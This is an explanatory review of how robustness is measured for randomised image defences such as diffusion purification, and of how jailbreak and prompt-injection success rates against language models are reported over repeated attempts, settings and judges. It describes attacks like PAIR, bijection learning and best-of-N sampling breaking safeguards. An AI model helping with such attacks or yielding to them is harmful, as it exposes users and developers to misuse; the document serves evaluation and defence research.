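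Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks do badly on randomised models, so the failure of such an attack is weak evidence that the defence isn't masking its gradients. They also point out that a defence with a huge number of possible random draws isn't necessarily hard to attack, because a change to the input that fools the model on a moderate number of draws often fools it on the others too.

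### Three scores and their threat models

Let *qᵢ* be the probability that the defence labels altered image *i* correctly on a fresh draw. An evaluator can average *qᵢ* over the images, count the images for which the correct label wins a majority vote over many draws, or count an image as robust only if it survives every one of *m* tries. The last score has an expected value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{\,m}$$

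if the attacker submits the same altered image each time. The three rules can give very different results for one image. The table assumes that only two labels compete in the vote.

| Correct on one draw | Correct in a vote of 101 draws | Correct on all 10 tries | Correct on all 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99.9% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 98% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.01% | about 0% |

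**Average accuracy over fresh draws** suits an attacker who gets one try per image. The attacker can practise privately without limit but can't know which random numbers the defence will draw. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep these draws secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

**Failure on any of *m* tries** is a suitable score when an attacker can resubmit the same image and needs only one success. Kassis and colleagues give filters for spam, phishing and child abuse images as cases where nothing stops the attacker from trying again. A login system that blocks an account after ten failures limits *m* to ten. Evaluators of language models use a similar rule when they count success over repeated attempts.

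**Majority-vote accuracy** suits a defence that classifies by majority vote. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that takes 100 random draws and can reject an image if too few agree. The randomness enters late in the network, so the extra draws add only 2% to the computation. For a defence that classifies from a single draw, majority-vote accuracy would measure a different system from the one in use.

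The any-of-*m* score can badly understate a defence's robustness when the attacker doesn't have *m* tries. If a model labels an image correctly 95% of the time, 100 tries produce at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even if nobody has altered the image. The score counts these ordinary errors as successful attacks. Evaluators who use it should give the unaltered images the same number of tries, because only the difference between the two error rates is due to the attack.

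An average doesn't show whether a defence fails on the same images each time. Suppose one defence always labels 60% of the altered images correctly and always fails on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of being right on every image at each try. Both average 60%. If an image counts only when it is labelled correctly on all ten of ten tries, the first defence still scores 60% and the second about 0.6%. Repeating the evaluation a few times and reporting the spread doesn't reveal this difference, because with 10,000 images the second defence's average would vary by only about 0.5 points from one evaluation to the next.

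### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification is the most heavily re-tested randomised defence of recent years. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The defence uses it to clean an image in two stages. First it adds random noise:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and a smaller α means more of it. Then the diffusion model removes the noise step by step, usually adding a little fresh noise along the way, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is supposed to drown out the attacker's small change while leaving the dog recognisable.

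DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes about 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10. GDMP, from the same year, also compares the image with the original input during denoising to preserve its content. The table shows how the two defences performed in successive tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same type of classifier. Each test purified the final altered image once.

| Test | Gradients | DiffPure | GDMP |
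|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | Approximate for DiffPure; purifier ignored for GDMP | 70.64% | 90.06% |
| Lee and Kim | Through a shorter denoising process | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| Kang, Song and Li | Extra losses at each denoising step | 46.88% | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Full | 62.11% | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full, with faults corrected | 48.05% | 19.53% |

The main obstacle was memory, because computing a gradient through 100 denoising steps normally requires storing every intermediate calculation. DiffPure's original evaluation avoided this with an approximation called the adjoint method. Later work identified that method as flawed, according to *ADBM* (2024), a paper on another diffusion purifier. Evaluations of other defences used BPDA, which replaces a troublesome layer with a simple substitute. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*,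 report that most researchers considered BPDA the strongest attack available. On GDMP, BPDA left 75.59% robust accuracy, three times as much as their attack using a shortened denoising process. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found that purifiers with short diffusion processes were more vulnerable, partly because their gradients were easier to compute. Some of the robustness of longer ones may therefore have come from the difficulty of computing their gradients.

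Full gradients became practical with checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else when needed. Kassis and colleagues found faults in the earlier implementations:

- **Rounding.** The recomputed steps ran the denoising network at slightly different times from the original ones. On one image, with DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself.
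- **Missing paths.** In GDMP, the attacker's change also affects the comparison with the original input. Earlier code left this effect out of the gradient.
- **Mismatched steps.** The code for DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, produced intermediate images with short denoising steps and then computed gradients as if the steps had been longer.

The drop from 62.11% to 48.05% can't be attributed to these faults alone, because Kassis and colleagues also used 128 draws per iteration. Their repeat of a stricter test by Liu and colleagues, with 20 iterations and ten draws, gives a better comparison. In this test, an image fails if any of 20 purifications of its final version gets a wrong label. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%, and GDMP's from 40.97% to 10.55%.

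The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Standard software doesn't compute gradients through that guidance by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient. The paper reported an accuracy of 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy was 25.78% when a vote of 128 draws decided the answer, and 2.73% when one wrong draw among the 128 counted as a failure.

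### What the scoring rule changes

Kassis and colleagues also varied the scoring rule, using a larger classifier and up to 100 iterations of AutoAttack on 256 images.

| Draws per check | DiffPure, any failure | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, any failure | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

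With 128 draws, DiffPure's accuracy is 17.58% if a single wrong draw counts as a failure and 47.72% if the draws are put to a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues recommend the vote and call the usual single-purification test statistically invalid. That criticism goes too far, because although one draw reveals little about one image, averaging over 256 images gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy on fresh draws, with a margin of about ±6 points. This is the right score for an attacker with one try. The fall from 70.64% to 48.05% corrects for a poor attack, since both figures measure the same thing. The 17.58% figure measures accuracy under a harsher condition, where the attacker can keep trying, and it also comes from a different classifier and a longer attack.

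The any-failure column applies a harsher test than its labels suggest. The attack checks for success at every iteration and stops as soon as it finds an error, so with ten draws per check it gets up to 1,000 tries. An image that the defence labels correctly 99.9% of the time would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries. Kassis and colleagues give clean accuracy for a single draw (89.06% for DiffPure), so the table doesn't show how many unaltered images would fail under the same rule. Chance errors can't explain all the failures, though. If they did, 128 draws per check should have broken many more images than ten, but DiffPure's figure hardly changed.

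Stopping early can distort the vote as well. Suppose the attack has reduced an image's chance of a correct label to 70%. In a vote of ten draws, at least six will be wrong about 5% of the time, so over 100 checks the attack is almost certain to succeed at least once. With 128 draws per vote, it would practically never succeed. This may partly explain why voting accuracy rises with the number of draws. An evaluator can remove the effect by scoring the final image again on fresh draws, just as fresh episodes remove the luck from choosing the strongest of many trained adversaries.

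The choice of score affects which attack looks stronger. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging gradients over all draws weakens an attack, and that it should concentrate on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reply that this has no advantage once the gradients are correct. On DiffPure with ten draws, their corrected version of DiffHammer left 38.28% robust accuracy under the vote, against 39.45% for the standard attack, a difference of three images. The gap was larger under the any-failure rule, at 10.16% against 17.19%. They attribute such differences to random variation, although 7 points is slightly more than the sampling margin even if the two results are treated as independent. An attack that looks for vulnerable draws could well have an advantage when one bad draw is enough. On GDMP, DiffHammer had no advantage under either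 rule, and did almost 9 points worse than the standard attack under the vote.

Voting didn't protect either defence against a different kind of attack, in which Kassis and colleagues made smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limited them by a measure of visible difference instead of the ℓ∞ distance. With the larger classifier and a vote of 128 draws, DiffPure kept 3.13% accuracy and GDMP 0.39%. These results matter to anyone who relies on the defences, but they fall outside the 8/255 threat model and don't replace the figures in the table. *TARO* (2026) repeated this kind of attack with 20 draws and got 0.0% for a version of DiffPure, while the paper's own new purifier kept substantially more accuracy. Given the record of purifiers tested by their own designers, that claim needs an independent re-test.

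### Fixing the randomness

When an attack on a randomised defence fails, the random draws may have protected the images, or the attack may have a fault. Carlini and colleagues recommend a check that helps to tell these apart:

1. Choose one set of random numbers and use it on every pass, both in the attack and in the scoring.
2. Attack again.
3. If the attack now succeeds, bring the randomness back gradually, for instance by choosing between two fixed sets and then among ten, and see whether the success rate starts to fall.

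If the attack fails at step 2, randomness can't be the reason, and the attack is probably broken. An exception is a defence that adds noise to an adversarially trained network, since the attack should fail on many images even without the noise. In that case, removing the budget limit helps check the attack, because a working attack should then succeed on every image.

Success at step 2 shows that the attack can work and that the defence depends on random numbers the attacker doesn't know. It doesn't refute the defence unless the attacker can predict those numbers, for example by learning the software's random seed.

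Liu and colleagues ran this check on two diffusion purifiers. The first uses random numbers both to add noise and to remove it. It kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the random numbers used to add noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew both sets. The second uses random numbers only to add noise, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifiers do little to remove the attacker's changes and are robust mainly because randomness keeps EOT from finding the most effective direction. But the best direction for one known draw may be useless on the next, so an attacker who faces fresh draws couldn't necessarily exploit it. The gap between EOT and the attack with known random numbers therefore doesn't measure the errors that EOT missed.

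A successful check doesn't guarantee correct gradients either. A rough gradient may be enough for the attack to succeed on an image when the randomness is fixed, but may fail when the attack has to find a change that works across many draws. The gradient therefore needs a separate test. Kassis and colleagues, for instance, checked that every image recomputed during the gradient calculation exactly matched the one from the original pass.

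## How are repeated attempts reported for language models?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, just as a randomised purifier can lead to different labels for the same altered image. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it may refuse a harmful request nine times and answer it the tenth. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. This rate measures how often an attacker gets an answer the model should have refused (a jailbreak), or how often the model follows an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page or document (a prompt injection).

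A language model's output usually can't be checked against a correct label, so a judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person but is more often a classifier or a second language model. The attacker can also reword a request completely, so most tests have no counterpart to the perturbation budget ε. The main limit is the number of attempts, and a simple script can make thousands.

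### What counts as a success

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds on request *i*. **Success per attempt** is the average of *pᵢ* over the requests. **Success within *k* attempts** is the share of requests on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, its expected value is

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

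which is the formula for attack restarts, turned round to count successes. **Success under any tested configuration** is the share of requests that at least one version of an attack breaks, when the evaluator tries several versions with different settings.

A few papers count a request as a success only if all *k* attempts succeed, rather than at least one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this rule to measure how reliable an attack is. For a request with *p* = 0.5, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time, while all ten succeed 0.1% of the time. The first figure rises with *k* and the second falls, so "success over ten attempts" is ambiguous unless the paper states which rule it uses.

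Some published comparisons mix these definitions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from one response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt on every request would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

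With enough attempts, unmodified requests can appear as effective as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with increased output randomness, and at least one response was judged successful for 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best method scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts per request, while unmodified requests scored 31% with one attempt. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent advantage over unmodified requests may have come from the extra attempts.

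### Why one average cannot be extrapolated

As with attack restarts, the average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many requests will be broken after many attempts. If every request succeeds 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts at each will break 87% of them. If half the requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each will break only 49%. Success within *k* attempts is highest for a given average when all requests are equally easy, so using the average as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives an upper limit.

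Published figures can fall far below that limit. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a 2025 Anthropic model on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares them with the formula's predictions from the first figure alone.

| Attempts | Reported success | Predicted from 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
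| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction is fairly close at ten attempts but 36 points too high at 100. This is probably because some test cases resist nearly every attempt, although attempts that resemble each other would have a similar effect.

Success rates can also become more or less spread out across requests while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The success rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of success per attempt to a small chance, which is enough over 49 attempts.

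Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict success at large numbers of attempts from a smaller test. They assume that the values of *pᵢ* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of requests that are still unbroken is then proportional to *N*^−α, which gives

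$$\text{ASR@}N\ \approx\ 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *n* is the number of attempts that the evaluator actually made on each request. The method has three steps:

1. Make *n* attempts on every request and count the successes on each.
2. Find the α and β that best explain those counts.
3. Put α and the measured success within *n* attempts into the formula.

If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.4, the unbroken share is predicted to shrink from 40% to 40% × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, at 1,000 attempts, which gives a success rate of about 84%. With a larger α, the unbroken share shrinks faster.

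Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. Putting each request's observed success rate *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ was off by 12.04 points. This method underestimates requests with no successes in the first 100 attempts, because it assumes they will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.005 per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

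The beta distribution is still an assumption and can be wrong. A beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 20.3 closely matches the first two Opus 4.5 figures, but it predicts 83% success within 100 attempts, while the reported figure is 63%. Feng and colleagues fitted their curve to 100 results for every request, which is much less risky than fitting one to two published averages.

### Success under any tested configuration

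Most attacks have settings, and papers often publish the result for the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two figures to put beside it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average one:

$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 when all configurations do equally well and close to 1 when only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks:

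$$\text{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal V}S(v)\right|}{|\mathcal P|}$$

Here 𝒱 is the set of configurations, *S*(*v*) is the set of requests that configuration *v* breaks, and 𝒫 is the set of all requests tested. Subtracting Union Coverage from 100% gives the per-example worst case.

Maple and colleagues used 100 harmful requests to test two existing attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on small open-weight models. PAIR had nine configurations (three templates, each with one, two or three rounds) and bijection learning had 36.

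| Attack and model | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

In the first row, 69% applies to an attacker who must use the best configuration throughout, 39.7% to one who picks a configuration at random, and at least 88% to one who can try them all on each request. The last figure is a minimum because the paper's detailed results give 88% for just the three templates with three rounds each, and adding the other six configurations could not lower it. The paper's introduction, however, gives the same 88% for templates and depths together.

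Union Coverage is most useful to defenders, because real attackers can switch settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best configuration of bijection learning succeeds on 17% of requests, but 43% of requests are vulnerable to at least one configuration. VSM is more useful for choosing between attacks, because it shows whether a published figure depends on finding the right settings.

VSM also depends on which configurations the researchers include. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the six strongest configurations have a mean of 65.7%. Over those six alone, VSM would be 0.19 instead of 0.803. Adding 30 configurations that rarely work raises VSM without changing the attack's strength. The six strongest all share a setting that, by the paper's definition, leaves every letter of the request unchanged, so researchers would need to test the plain requests to show how much the attack contributes.

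Maple and colleagues conclude from the high unions that different templates break different requests. Chance could explain this too. With one round, the three PAIR templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of requests on Mistral-7B, and 48% together. If each template's successes fell on requests at random, the expected union would be

$$1-0.81\times0.83\times0.76\approx 49\%$$

With three rounds, the same calculation gives 93%, compared with the measured 88%. Running the best template three times might therefore have broken about as many requests as running all three once. An evaluator can check this by giving the best configuration as many attempts as the whole set gets. Either way, 88% of the requests did break, so that figure still describes what an attacker with several tries can achieve.

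### When more attempts change the ranking

Feng and colleagues found that one attack did worse than another on GPT-4.1-mini with a single attempt but better within 15 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found a similar reversal on Vicuna, a small model, when they changed how many responses two attacks could collect for each of 50 requests (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, October 2026).

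| Attack | Original test | Success | Revised test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. Rewriting had both fewer responses and fewer separate searches in the revised test, so the experiment can't show which reduction mattered more.

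A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B 100 times each at a common default temperature. With one response per request, none had succeeded under any of the study's three judges. With 100 responses per request, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, a trained classifier for 80% of requests, and a language model with written scoring rules for 50%. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%.

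Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for any of these differences. With 50 requests, each percentage has a sampling margin of up to ±14 points. The gaps of 32 and 50 points are hard to explain by the choice of requests, but the team ran each complete experiment only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. All three models were small.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends choosing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting success at each, so that nobody can select only a flattering result afterwards. It also asks evaluators to state what happens after an early success and how much the attempts differ, since ten near-copies of the same prompt are a much weaker test than ten different prompts.

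### What developers' system cards report

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests at release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts, type of environment and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the results for a system that operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on, were:

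| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | – |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

In a restricted coding environment, the attack success rate against the same model was 0% across 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Reporting the result from only one of these environments would be very misleading about the model.

The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses fewer attempts. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The figures for the older Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%, and attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that its evaluations use the final version of the model with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise.

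The 2.0% is not comparable with the 57.1% for Opus 4.6, because the tests and the numbers of attempts differ. It also doesn't determine the success rate after 200 attempts on the same benchmark. If attempts are independent, that rate is at most about 24%, and it would be far lower if only a few of the test cases can be broken at all.

The figure was even lower in browser tests, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios are a fair sample, zero in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The result also depends on how strong the attacks were. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences they re-tested, although many of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

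Stating the number of attempts doesn't always mean that the rate is cumulative. An Anthropic page on prompt-injection defences reports a 1.4% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in browser use with improved safeguards, where the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The 1.4% is a share of attacks, not of environments. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, an average of 1.4 attempts succeeded in each. Every environment may have been breached at least once, or 1.4% of them may have been breached on every attempt and the rest never.

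### Errors by the judge

Unlike an image classifier's error, which anyone can confirm, a jailbreak counts as a success only because the judge says so. Let α now be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

$$\text{reported ASR}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

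In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. Equal overall accuracy doesn't make a comparison fair if the judge makes different kinds of errors on different models. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models.

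False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% give a reported success rate of 2.9%, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's false positives. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report success on 39.5% of requests within 50 attempts, even if every attempt had failed. False negatives matter less, because the attacker can try again after the judge misses a success. In the experiment with 100 unchanged requests per prompt, a false positive rate of 0.7% could by itself have produced the 50% success rate, although the manual estimate of 42% suggests that most of the successes were real. These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent.

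Judges can disagree far more than this. One attack in the same study had a success rate of 96.0% under the search for refusal phrases, the highest of eight, and 2.7% under the language-model judge, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. Another attack scored 0% under the trained classifier and 37.3% under the language-model judge. Those two judges may define success differently, so neither is necessarily wrong. The language-model judge also helped guide two of the attacks, which may have favoured responses that it scores highly. Nobody had independently checked its accuracy on this task.

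Even a perfect judge of whether the model complied can't correct for harmless requests in the test set. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the supposedly harmful requests in one study included asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one in ten requests in the study's political activities category a clear violation of the developer's policy.

An evaluator can estimate a judge's error rates by having people label a random sample of responses, separately for each model and attack. For success per attempt, the formula then gives a correction:

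$$\alpha=\frac{\text{reported ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the example above, (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) recovers the true 50%. The correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because small errors in either change the result a lot. The same error rates also can't be used to correct the rate of success within *k* attempts, because one false positive among the *k* responses is enough to count the request as a success. For that figure, it is simpler to have people check each successful request's flagged responses until they confirm a success or have checked them all.
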